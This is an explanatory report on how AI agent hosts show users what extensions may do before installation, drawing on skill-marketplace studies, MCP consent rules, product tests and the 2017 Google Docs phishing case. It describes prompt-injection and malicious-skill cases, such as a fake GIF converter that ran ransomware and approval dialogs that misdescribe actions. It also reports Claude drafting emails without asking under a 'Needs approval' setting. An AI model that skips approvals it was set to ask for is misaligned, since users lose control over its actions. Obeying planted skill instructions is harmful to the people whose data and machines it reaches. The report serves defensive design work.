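# Permission prompts for AI agent extensions: showing users exactly what they authorise before installation

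## What is being asked for when an agent extension is installed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending messages or running commands. The host is the application around the model, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, or the ChatGPT application. It runs the agent, carries out the actions the model proposes, draws the screens the user sees and installs whatever the user adds. Under the architecture of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems, the host also manages consent by enforcing security policies and handling the user's authorisation decisions.

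An extension is anything a user adds to an agent to give it new abilities, and its publisher is the person or company that writes and distributes it. One marketplace for skills, a type of extension, grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later, according to two crawls cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts the agent may run. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen products now support it. According to the same paper, the host starts by putting the name and description of every installed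 skill into the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model judges a skill relevant to a request, it reads the full instructions. If those call for a script, the agent runs it, and the model sees the output but not the source code.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. A tool is a named operation with defined inputs, such as looking up an appointment or querying a table. The examples on the protocol's home page include Google Calendar, databases and search engines. Some servers run on the user's machine and others run remotely. Roughly, a server gives the agent new operations to call, while a skill gives it instructions for doing a job, though a skill with scripts also brings its own code.

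A plugin packages these parts together. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, gives the example of a deployment assistant. Its skill explains how an organisation prepares a software release and when to roll one back, and its MCP server connects the agent to the platform where the release happens. Each plugin carries a manifest, a machine-readable file. In a full manifest, the publisher states the extension's identity, its version and the permissions it requests. The minimal manifest in Agent Plugins 1.0, the open specification Kirschner helps to maintain, holds only the specification version and the plugin's name. Each host decides how to handle permissions, approval flows and isolation.

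ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, were much more confined than the extensions now called plugins. They ran on the provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in their manifests. Li and colleagues use them as the reference point for later formats because they were the only widely deployed mechanism whose declared operations matched its possible actions. They were also hard to write, and few people used them. Newer formats gained flexibility by dropping the restriction to declared operations.

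### Permission and ambient authority

Suppose a self-employed translator is tired of copying receipts out of her email and finds Receipt Filer, an invented extension used here as the running example. It reads one folder of her mail, saves the receipts to one folder on her laptop, and sends the amounts and dates to one accounting site. It doesn't need command-line access.

A permission is a named right to do one kind of thing to one set of resources. It can be split into an action, a resource and a limit. Receipt Filer needs to read (the action) her mail (the resource), but only in the folder where she keeps receipts (the limit). The limit matters most here because without it the same request would also cover her clients' unpublished manuscripts and letters from her doctor.

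The idea is older than agents. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define authority as the ability of a subject to access a resource. They illustrate it with the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. In their example, Alice may read one file and write to another, and her cell for a third is empty. Receipt Filer's row would have three filled cells and many empty ones. A good answer to "what am I agreeing to?" would tell the translator what Receipt Filer can access and what it can't.

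In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) build a version of this for skills. Each entry in their manifest combines a capability, such as READ_FILE or POST_WEB, with an effect (allow, ask the user, or deny) and optional constraints, such as limiting the skill to files in the current workspace. Their survey of 1,260 marketplace skills offers some encouragement that such a list would be short enough to read. They found explicit instructions to act on some resource in 784 of the skills, and those skills involved 1.8 types of resource on average, most often ordinary files. But when two of the researchers wrote full manifests for a set of more complex skills, the manifests averaged 7.4 permissions each, which is a fair amount to read on one screen.

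Most skills rely on ambient authority rather than a list of permissions. Ambient authority is the access an extension gets by running inside a program that already has it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills that run on the user's own machine. Such a skill inherits everything the host process can reach, including configuration files and stored passwords, and nobody authorises each credential separately. The agent reads the skill's instructions and fills in a command, which the host runs with the user's own privileges, as *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes for Claude Code.

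Pandey and colleagues write that installation "is a copy", in which the user puts a folder where the agent will look for it. The copy gives the session no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct an agent that already has access to the shell, the files, the network connection and the credentials. If the translator's agent can open a command line, Receipt Filer can tell it to open one, whether or not filing receipts requires it.

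Pandey and colleagues examined how skills use that standing access in 6,309 listings from two marketplaces. They found evidence of shell execution in half of the listings, file reading in 35%, file writing and outbound network traffic in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%. A language model inferred these capabilities by reading each bundle, and the sample deliberately omits the most popular listings and the unused ones, so the percentages should not be read as rates for whole marketplaces. They also don't measure malice, since a legitimate build tool needs a shell too.

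Ambient authority also depends on where the extension runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) on Anthropic's programming interface but with full local privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation modes too. So the claim that "skills can read everything" is true only of particular hosts in particular configurations. This is a problem for the translator, who is unlikely to know which configuration she has.

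The skill format has an "allowed-tools" field, which a publisher can use to list tools that the specification defines as pre-approved to run. The field is easily misread as a set of limits, but a longer list means fewer confirmation prompts. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent the field removes the prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes an example from Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, in which a skill for converting images contains one small script and can pre-approve the shell in order to run it. The user then sees no prompt for the script, and the approval also covers other shell commands.

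### Installing, granting and approving

People discussing consent tend to confuse three decisions. Installing an extension means putting it where the host will load it. Granting a permission means deciding what the extension may access. Approving an action means allowing one particular step while the agent is working. An installation prompt is the screen on which the user accepts or refuses an extension's permissions before the host adds it, so it should cover both installation and permissions. A runtime prompt lets the user approve or refuse a single action during a task.

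Users often approve everything with one click. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user reviews and what she authorises. She reads a description, and perhaps the contents of SKILL.md on that day, but her approval covers every action available to the agent in all future sessions, even if the skill's contents later change. In their example, security researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill advertised as a GIF converter that downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless-looking output to the agent. A user who agrees to convert GIFs has no reason to think she has agreed to downloads of executable programs. This skill was a demonstration, but Li and colleagues also list real campaigns.

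Refusing to install an extension is the only decision that keeps its text away from the model altogether. This matters because a skill can steer an agent before the agent has called any tool. Pan and colleagues treat this influence on the model's context as something to govern separately from the skill's actions. Limiting access to files or websites does not remove it. Installation is also the time to notice that the publisher is unfamiliar, or that a receipt tool requests command-line access.

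But even a careful installation prompt cannot reveal harmful content that appears only after installation. Li and colleagues describe a script that is harmless when a reviewer reads it but later fetches a poisoned version of a package it depends on. Other skills tell the agent to download instructions or code from a web address whose owner can change the contents at any time. Even a legitimate skill may read a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions.

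Granted permissions can still help in such cases if the host has enforcement, meaning software that blocks any action outside those permissions. If Receipt Filer may send data to only one site and may not open a command line, the same restrictions apply to a poisoned update. The update also could not rewrite the standing instruction files that many agents read at startup, a change that Li and colleagues note can persist after the skill is removed. Enforcement cannot prevent misuse within the granted permissions. For example, Receipt Filer could still send the accounting site the wrong amounts or the full text of every message in the receipts folder.

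Pan and colleagues tested their permission system on three agents, using 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with copies carrying malicious instructions. When the malicious instructions blended in with the skill's ordinary work, attacks succeeded in 35.3% of runs without the system and in 20.7% with its enforcement switched on. The setup approved every declared permission automatically, so a sceptical user might have blocked more attacks.

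A runtime prompt can show details that were not available at installation. When the agent is about to send fourteen receipts to an address the translator does not recognise, the host can show her the address. SkillGuard's design lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Session approval keeps the original constraints, so approval for one folder does not extend to the next. However, a prompt may identify a script only by name, as in "Run file_backup.py?", without showing what the script does. In one of the attacks in Pan and colleagues' test, a script with that name sent the user's document to an attacker's server. Runtime prompts also repeatedly interrupt other work. Most research on how people respond to agents concerns these prompts, and applying it to the calmer moment of installation requires a further inference.

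### Who writes the words

The text on the permission screen that the translator sees before installing Receipt Filer has three possible authors.

The publisher has usually already written a description of the extension. Every skill must have one, of up to 1,024 characters, and the specification advises publishers to include keywords that help agents pick the skill for the right tasks. The description therefore serves agents as well as people. Li and colleagues note that nothing in the format checks it against the instructions that follow.

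The model could write the prompt instead. It could read the whole folder, summarise it in plain language and answer her questions, which neither of the others does well. But it would be summarising text that the publisher wrote, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish material it should describe from instructions it should follow.

The host could instead write the prompt, using fixed software that always turns a given permission in a list into the same sentence. The prompt would be drier and wouldn't tell users how well Receipt Filer files receipts. It would be only as accurate as the permission list and the enforcement behind it. A cryptographic signature can show which key approved the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete.

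Many products put little information on this screen or omit it, so it is still undecided which of the three should show the translator what she is authorising.

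## What do agent products show before installation today?

Users who add a skill to an agent usually see no list of permissions. Those who add an MCP server that runs on their own machine may see the command that starts it. Commercial agents have permission settings, but these mostly matter once the user has connected an account or a folder.

Much of this is because the skill, plugin and MCP formats all leave the permission screen to the host. Only MCP has firm rules about what the screen must contain, and those rules cover only one kind of installation.

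### Skills and plugins

The closest thing to a permission list in a skill is the optional allowed-tools field, which lists pre-approved tools. The specification's example, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), pre-approves two shell programs (git and jq) and file reading. It does not limit which files the skill may read. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it may differ between agents.

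Products differ in how they support the field. According to Docker's documentation, it can limit which of the main agent's tools a separately running skill inherits. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores the field, according to Li and colleagues. Claude Code reads it, but researchers disagree about the effect. Li and colleagues treat the list as a restriction that Claude Code enforces. Pandey and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, describe it as a grant that lasts for one turn and restricts nothing. The second reading better fits the specification's word "pre-approved". Since two teams of security researchers read the same line in opposite ways, the translator considering Receipt Filer has little chance of getting it right.

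Li and colleagues argue that an unreliable limit is worse than none. A user who relies on a restriction that her host discards is more confident than she should be.

Agent Plugins 1.0, published in August 2026, avoids this problem by specifying almost nothing about permissions. It defines where a plugin's skills and server settings go in a folder, so that different hosts can load them. Kirschner leaves permissions, isolation, installation, updates, the user interface and any checks on signatures or the publisher's identity to each host. Hosts that support the format include VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro. The translator could therefore open the same plugin folder in five products and see five different installation screens.

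The format's maintainers want evidence that hosts will give a new feature the same meaning before they standardise it, which is a reason to leave permissions out. If some hosts ignored a portable permission list, it would repeat the trouble with allowed-tools. But without such a list, publishers have no portable way to declare precise limits. A plugin can also carry a private folder that one host uses and others ignore. This folder can contain hooks, for example, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set moments. The same plugin may therefore do more in one product than in another, so no single description of its abilities would be accurate everywhere.

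### Consent rules in the Model Context Protocol

The written principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) go further. They require that users understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. A host must obtain consent before it exposes the user's data to a server or invokes any tool, and it should treat a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that it cannot enforce these principles, so whether users actually get to consent depends on each host's maker.

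The latest version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a substantial rewrite of how hosts and servers exchange messages but lists no change to the consent principles. It does deprecate Roots, a feature that let a server request a list of the folders it should work in. Roots never blocked access to other folders, so users lose little protection without it. New servers should instead receive folder names through ordinary settings or tool inputs. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Roots will be supported for at least twelve more months.

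The firm rules concern local servers, which are programs that users download and run on their own machines. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a host that offers one-click setup of a local server must first display a consent dialog. The dialog must show the exact command the host will execute, in full and with every argument, and warn that the operation is potentially dangerous because it executes code on the user's system. The user must explicitly approve and be able to cancel.

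VS Code and Cursor had such dialogs before the rule existed, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, the proposal behind the rule. The proposal expresses concern that, without a written requirement, other makers would unknowingly build unsafe installation flows, and that people were growing used to running anything labelled "MCP server". In 2025 the developer blog den.dev welcomed VS Code's dialog as a necessary first step against commands that run silently, and called for stronger protections.

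An exact command is useful to a programmer. For Receipt Filer it might be `npx receipt-filer`, which fetches a program of that name and runs it. The translator would learn the program's name but not what it would do with her mail. The security guidance describes three kinds of attack on local servers: a malicious startup command, malicious code inside the server, and an insecure server that a hostile website can reach while it runs. Displaying the command helps even a programmer with only the first of these.

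The guidance also recommends steps that hosts may skip. A host should highlight risky patterns in the command, such as a request for administrator rights, and warn about access to sensitive places such as the home directory. It should warn that the server runs with the host's privileges, start the server in a sandbox with minimal access, and let the user grant particular folders or network connections. Together, these steps would give the translator something close to a real permission list, but a host already meets the mandatory part if it displays the command and a warning, with buttons to approve or cancel.

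These rules don't cover skills or remote servers. A remote server usually gets access to the user's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another for a person. The request lists "scopes", OAuth's term for permissions. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when a task needs them, and it warns that people decline dialogs that list too many. But if the server's first reply doesn't name the scopes it needs, the host requests every scope the server advertises. The translator might therefore see a long list of every permission Receipt Filer might use, or a short list that grows later. A short first request gives an attacker less to steal, but it makes the first screen a poor guide to what the extension will eventually access.

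### What skills declare and what they can do

Pandey and colleagues also used their marketplace sample to measure how publishers fill in the allowed-tools field. The sample contained 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on skillsmp and ClawHub, scanned between 28 July and 25 August 2026. A language model read each skill's files, and an agent ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox while software logged processes, tool calls and network traffic. For most listings, a model from a different company assessed the logs.

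Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 (about one in eight) listed any tools. There was evidence of at least one of the more serious abilities, such as running shell commands or sending data over the network, in 4,431 skills. Even if all 770 were among them, that leaves 3,661 skills, or 58% of the sample, with a serious ability and no readable declaration of any kind.

The declarations that did exist were often wrong. Of the 770 skills with declarations, 457 (59%) omitted something the skill appeared able to do, 304 (39%) included something it showed no sign of using, and 157 did both. Only 166 (22%) had neither problem. Publishers most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading without apparent need. On ClawHub, 88% of skills with declarations omitted something, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

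Publishers don't use this field to promise that a skill will use only the listed tools, so the 59% figure does not mean that 59% of them misled anyone. The host's normal prompts still apply to unlisted tools. Over-listing has a more direct effect because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't appear to need. Where the host still prompts for unlisted tools, a receipt tool that pre-approved the shell for no reason would worry a careful user more than one that used the shell without listing it.

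Even a fully accurate declaration would leave gaps, because the field has no entry for access to stored credentials or environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system, often including secret keys). If Receipt Filer read the translator's saved passwords, its publisher would have no standard way to declare it. The comparison therefore covers only the five kinds of ability that the field can express.

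These numbers depend on how a model labelled each skill. Pandey and colleagues work partly for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, and they had no outside standard to check its labels against. Human reviewers read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed threats, but that tested how well the scanner detects malice, not how accurately it lists abilities. In the sandbox runs, 91 of the declaring skills used at least one comparable ability, and 54 of those used a kind they had not declared. This offers some support for the numbers, but most skills ran only once, without a control run, so some of that activity may have come from the test agent itself. The finding that few skills declare anything is much more reliable, since checking it requires only reading a field.

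Pandey and colleagues also write in their introduction that installation "asks the user to approve nothing beyond the copy itself". They are describing how skills work and didn't test installation screens across products. A particular host may add its own warning, and a marketplace may add a check. According to its documentation, skillsmp runs automated security scans at installation, while ClawHub documents no compulsory review before publication. The researchers did not evaluate either arrangement. Even if Receipt Filer passed a scan for malicious code, the translator still wouldn't know from that which folders it can read.

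As an alternative, they sketch a profile that a marketplace or an independent assessor could produce from the skill's files. In their invented example, the profile of a skill that uploads reports lists four abilities, with evidence for each: running a script through the shell, reading a local report, retrieving a secret key and sending data to an outside service. It also includes an instruction for the reviewer to check whether the destination is authorised. The main appeal is that the publisher writes none of the profile. Nobody has tested whether such a profile helps people decide, and the researchers say that one sandbox run would miss some of what a skill can do.

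### The consent gap

Li and colleagues also define the consent gap more exactly, crediting the idea to Cherny's earlier report on the GIF converter. Let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent, including file operations, network calls and launching other programs. Let *D* be the set of actions that a skill declares through its description and optional fields. The gap is *A* \ *D*, the set of actions that the agent can take but the skill does not declare.

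For Receipt Filer, *D* might contain three entries, for one mail folder, one laptop folder and one accounting site. If the translator's agent has shell access, *A* contains nearly everything she can do on her computer. ChatGPT Plugins could perform only their declared operations, so they had almost no gap by this measure. Users also switched them on for one conversation at a time, whereas a skill stays approved until someone removes it.

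A host can shrink the gap by isolating skills, which reduces *A*. But Li and colleagues point out that isolation is hard to judge without a good *D*. Suppose the translator's host confines Receipt Filer to her documents folder. Neither she nor an automated auditing tool can tell whether that is too much access or too little, because the skill's developer never had to state what it needs.

Their account probably overstates what happens without further confirmation. They write that the skill can direct any action in *A* without separate approval. That is true of what the user agrees to at installation, but many hosts still show a prompt at runtime before at least some actions. How much protection these prompts give depends on whether they appear when the settings imply they will.

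### Permission settings in five commercial agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's desktop agent Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat mode and its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder; agent mode had no permissions to grant. They then assigned tasks, repeated them under each available setting, withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

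This study examined permissions in use, not installation screens. Applying it to installation requires a modest inference, because a promise made on an installation screen means little if the host later enforces the chosen setting loosely.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that permission was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence compared with the log. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

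The setting's name suggests that the user will be asked before the product creates a draft, but the product infers approval from the user's request. This could be defended, since someone who asks for a draft has in a sense already approved it, and a second question would be tiresome. Michael and Roesner found no way to switch the inference off, apart from blocking the permission or revoking access to the tool. They report it only for drafts, but it would matter more for an action that is hard to undo.

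Claude Cowork users could not take back permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, and the on-screen warning suggested that starting a new task would end it. But the old session stayed in the application's history and still had the permission when the researchers reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently remove it only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the application.

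OpenAI's products varied more. In chat mode, ChatGPT requested approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. Codex asked for approval by default, but a clearly labelled switch let users turn on automatic review by a language model. This review applied to every tool in the session, so users could not keep manual approval for the shell while automating approval for other tools.

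All five products are closed source, so Michael and Roesner could observe behaviour but not the rules behind it. Their results also cover only a few weeks, and the software changes quickly. Still, they note that a broader survey found similar faults. For that survey, presented at CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Zhang and Wang examined 18 web agents. They reported overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing access. They also found that the authorisation a user selects in the interface can differ from the one that takes effect in the system. Claude's "Needs approval" setting is a clear example of this mismatch.

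### Comparing the screens

In the table below, the rows on skills and local servers cover installation. The other rows come from Michael and Roesner's walkthrough and cover access the user has already connected or the product already has. "Unclear" marks points that could not be determined from their outside view of the products.

| Product and occasion | What the user sees | Who supplies the words | Whether limits hold |
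|---|---|---|---|
| Skill copied into an agent's folder | Usually no permission list | The publisher writes the description and any allowed-tools list | Depends on the host's isolation; Claude Code does not confine a skill to its listed tools |
| VS Code or Cursor, one-click setup of a local MCP server | A consent dialog; current MCP rules require the exact command | The server's configuration supplies the command; the host supplies the warning | MCP recommends a sandbox but does not require one |
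| Claude, connected Gmail account | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Anthropic supplies the three options; the source of the permission names is unclear | Partly: "Needs approval" sometimes let a draft through without a prompt |
| Claude Cowork, local folder | A request for access, such as deleting files in the folder | Unclear | Reopened sessions keep access that the user cannot revoke in the application |
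| ChatGPT chat mode, connected Gmail account | A request before each action that a permission covers | Unclear | The user decides each time and cannot approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode, remote browser | No permission settings | Nobody | The user can set no limits |
| Codex, local folder | Approval requests by default; optional review by a model | Unclear | The optional review covers every tool in the session |

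Claude's Gmail settings come closest to a permission list, since they name actions and let the user block each one. For a local server, the most precise line on the screen is the command, which comes from the server's own configuration. For a skill, the translator may have only the publisher's description to judge it by.

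## Who can change the words the user reads?

Suppose the translator's host shows a full installation prompt for Receipt Filer, with a name, publisher, icon, description, reason for the request, list of permissions and two buttons. The publisher may have written most of it, and a model may have reworded some of the rest, but it would all look like a single message from the host.

Consent screens for online accounts already combine content from different sources in this way. When an outside application requests access to a Google account, Google draws the screen, but the developer supplies the application's name, logo, support email address and policy links, as Google's *Submit for brand verification* explains. The table below gives the same breakdown for an agent extension. Hosts differ, so the middle column gives the likely source of each field.

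| Field | Who supplies it | What a false value would do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension name | The publisher | The user thinks of a product she knows and gives access to a different one |
| Publisher name | The publisher, unless the host or marketplace checks it | The user trusts a stranger as she would trust a known company |
| Icon | The publisher | A familiar logo suggests a familiar product before she has read anything |
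| Description | The publisher; a model may shorten it | She agrees to one task and the extension does another, or does more |
| Stated reason | The publisher or the model | A permission the extension doesn't need looks necessary |
| Permission list | The publisher requests the permissions; the host or the model turns them into sentences | She grants access she never considered, or refuses a harmless extension |
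| Button labels | The host | She misjudges what her click does or how long its effect lasts |

The host can verify only a few of these fields, such as what its own buttons do and, if it enforces permissions, which ones it will allow. With enforcement, a publisher who leaves network access off the list only breaks their own extension. Without it, the extension still works and the omission misleads the user. The host can do little to check a publisher's stated reasons, though these may well influence people. Researchers have tested this influence in an experiment with app developers' explanations.

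A host can also show users a publisher's claim in the host's own words. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the labels that a server can attach to its tools, which are a title and four yes-or-no hints, including whether the tool only reads data and whether it can destroy any. The protocol's warning about untrusted tool descriptions covers these labels too. A host should assume that a tool without hints can change or destroy things and reach outside systems, so any hint that departs from these defaults makes the tool look safer. If a host turned the read-only hint into "This extension cannot change your files", the translator would reasonably take that as the host's own finding.

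The model has the most influence over runtime prompts. Weng (2026) writes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding agents write the descriptions in their own approval dialogs, so the user approves a summary by the agent whose action she is supposed to be checking. Security researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that approval dialogs in several coding agents could describe something other than what ran. Installation prompts are separate from runtime prompts, but a host that let the model write them would rely on the same kind of summary.

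### Omission, error and reassurance

A prompt can mislead by leaving out a permission, describing one wrongly, or surrounding a true statement with reassurance. All three can happen even when the publisher is honest and the model is well-behaved.

Omission is the easiest to produce, because a summary has to leave something out. A model asked to describe Receipt Filer in one sentence might write that it "finds your receipts and sends the totals to your accounting site". That's a fair account, but it doesn't mention that Receipt Filer also writes files to her laptop. The publisher's description might leave this out too, because saving a file seems too ordinary to mention. Pandey and colleagues found that publishers omit abilities from the allowed-tools field more often than not, and a model that repeats the publisher's account will leave out whatever the publisher did.

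A permission label can be wrong without anyone lying, because the system may guess what the user wants. In runtime tests by Michael and Roesner, Claude created email drafts without asking under its "Needs approval" setting, apparently because it made such a guess. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a stricter design for customer-service agents. If a customer explains why she wants to cancel something, the system records the explanation as information, but it still presents the cancellation separately and waits for her to confirm it.

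A prompt can also be wrong because whoever wrote it misunderstood the permission system. Claude Cowork's inaccurate warning about when its delete permission ends may be an example. A subtler problem can arise in *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, where two permissions can cover the same calendar month and removing one may leave the month accessible through the other. The message "October permission removed" would correctly describe the change to the list, but a user would probably take it to mean that the agent could no longer see October.

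Reassuring text changes how the user reads a permission, even when the prompt states that permission correctly. Suppose the prompt says that Receipt Filer can read all of the translator's mail, then adds that it "only uses your mail to make bookkeeping easier". The publisher may sincerely believe this. A model might add that many receipt tools request the same access, which could also be true. Neither remark helps her judge whether this extension needs the whole mailbox, but both make the request seem less worth questioning. Reassurance is also harder for software to detect than a missing or altered permission, which a program can find by comparing the prompt with the permission list. A friendly sentence that contradicts nothing in the list would pass that check.

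### The "Google Docs" incident of May 2017

On Wednesday 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving an email that appeared to share a Google Docs document with them. It often came from someone they knew. According to *Fell Prey to Google Docs phishing scam?* (Brinkmann, 2017), the message was a single sentence with a blue button.

The button linked to accounts.google.com, Google's own sign-in service, according to SANS Internet Storm Center, which reports on security threats. SecureWorld reported at the time that users chose an account on their actual Google account screen and then saw a Google permission screen. It accurately listed permission to read, send, delete and manage the user's email and to access their contacts. But the attacker had chosen the name on the screen, "Google Docs", when registering the application.

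A truthful permission list did little to protect anyone who believed the requester's name. Google already stored these people's email, so a request from Google to manage it may have seemed odd but hardly dangerous. Fixed software wrote the permission lines without a language model, but it displayed the name the requester had chosen as though Google had verified it.

If the user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to her contacts. Google (2017) reported that it ended the campaign within an hour by removing the fake pages and applications and sending protective updates through Gmail and other services. It also revoked all the access users had granted to the attacker.

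Google said fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected. Fox News reported that Gmail had more than 1 billion monthly users, so the upper limit would be roughly one million accounts. Vice reported that the attacker had tricked "around one million people", which seems to treat that upper limit as a count. Google didn't specify whether "affected" meant granting access or only receiving the email, so the number of people who clicked "Allow" is uncertain.

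Accounts of the damage differed too. Finkle and Sharp (2017), in *Spam campaign targets Google users with malicious link*, reported that security experts told Reuters victims had given the attacker access to their emails, contacts and online documents. Roberts (2017), in *Everyone’s Getting Blasted With This Google Docs Scam*, reprinted Google's later statement that the campaign had accessed and used contact information and that its investigation had found no other data exposed. These accounts are mostly consistent, because the experts described what the permission allowed and Google described what the attacker did with it. This does not explain the experts' mention of documents, since the request that SANS reproduced covered only mail and contacts.

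The researcher Andre DeMarre had described this weakness in October 2011 on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, according to Vice. He imagined someone registering an application under the name "Google, Inc." A user who trusted both the consent screen and Google would then click "Allow". DeMarre said he reported the problem to Google in 2012 and suggested checking each application's name against the web address of the company behind it. By his account, Google paid him a modest bounty and replied that it would detect and respond to impostors but did not intend to make that check. Five years later, there was still no mechanism to stop an outside application from using the name of one of Google's own, according to CIO's *Google will review web apps that want access to its users' data*.

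Google then changed the process in stages. On 11 May, Agarwal (2017) announced in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* that Google was updating its publishing process, risk assessment and consent page to detect misleading names. Some new applications would need a manual review, which Google aimed to finish in three to seven business days. Until the review was complete, users would see an error message instead of the consent page and could not grant access.

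In July 2017, Google introduced an "unverified app" screen, shown before the consent page for new applications awaiting verification (Google, 2017). Users had to type "continue" to get past it, according to eWeek's *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps*. For small programs built with Apps Script, its scripting tool, Google also added a reminder to "consider whether you trust" an application before granting access.

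Google now shows a developer's chosen name and logo on the consent screen only after verifying them, according to its *Manage OAuth App Branding*. Until then, users see only the application's domain. Developers may not use names such as "Gmail for Android", though "PDF Viewer for Google Drive" is acceptable. A changed name may need a new check before users see it. Verification seems to protect users better than the July warning, since it works even for someone who types "continue" without thinking. But the check, which usually takes a few minutes, covers only the application's public identity, and Google handles approval for certain kinds of data access separately. From a verified name, the translator would learn who was asking for her mail, but little about what they would do with it.

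An agent host could likewise withhold Receipt Filer's name and icon until someone had checked them. A mistake might be harder to correct, though. Google could revoke the attacker's access everywhere because that access ran through its own service, but an agent host's maker may have no way to remove every installed copy of a skill within an hour.

### The case for letting a model explain

Fixed sentences can be accurate without telling users enough. "May write to one local folder" is correct, but the translator may wonder which folder, and why a receipt tool needs it. A model could generate plain answers that relate the permission to the job she wants done, in whatever language she reads best. Weng acknowledges that having trusted software display an action faithfully doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, and Weng didn't test this with people.

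Of the 21 research proposals and systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six use ordinary language in the opposite direction, letting users write their own permissions. This spares users from learning a special notation and gives them more freedom than a fixed menu. In AC4A, a user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a model converts this into a formal permission, which she can review and edit before the system adds it. This is a sensible use of a model, because the user knows what she asked for and can check the result against it. But she must be able to read the formal permission. If she can't, she needs another explanation, and a model that misunderstood her request could also misdescribe the result.

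At installation the user has less information, since the publisher wrote the request and she is seeing it for the first time. The model would be working partly from the publisher's text, which may contain omissions, reassurance, or instructions aimed at the model. Translation adds a smaller risk. If the word "only" disappears from "only the receipts folder", the permission appears to cover the whole mailbox, or she may stop noticing that limits exist. A host's maker could avoid this in the permission lines by having people translate and check a fixed set of sentences in advance. That would not help with a question the maker hadn't anticipated, such as why a tool requests access to a particular folder.

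The usual solution is to show the model's explanation without treating it as authoritative. Weng's design shows the agent's narration only as clearly labelled, untrusted text, and separate software describes the action. Authorization Closure Graph also has a mediator, rather than the agent, write the confirmation. For Receipt Filer, the host would write the permission list, and the model's comments would appear separately and could not change the list or the buttons.

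Labelling deals with omissions and errors reasonably well, because the full list stays on the screen and a careful reader can compare it with the model's commentary. It does less to counter reassurance, because a user may still read the friendly commentary, skip the list above it and click "Allow" despite the label. That is a reason to show the commentary only when she asks for it, and to keep the model from recommending an answer.

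## What must a system do to compose the prompt itself?

Keeping the model's comments away from the permission list helps the translator only if the host controls that list from reading the extension's file to receiving her click. In a system-composed prompt, fixed host software produces all statements about permissions from verified data, and the model writes none of them. Engineers worked out most of the requirements long before agents existed, first for operating systems and later for signatures and payments.

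### Trusted displays before agents

In December 1985 the US Department of Defense published a standard for secure computer systems, commonly called the Orange Book. It used the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. According to the patent *Trusted path mechanism for an operating system*, the standard defined a trusted path as a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with that base. The *trusted path* entry in NIST's security glossary adds that only the user or the system's security functions can activate the path, and that untrusted software cannot imitate it. In an agent product, the trusted path is a channel between the user and the host for prompts that neither the agent nor an extension can draw on, cover or answer.

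The patent *Method for executing trusted-path commands* (2005) explains why the Orange Book required a trusted path in its higher security classes. A trusted computing base generally can't guarantee that other software displays information faithfully. For example, an untrusted program that displays the security log can hide the suspicious entries.

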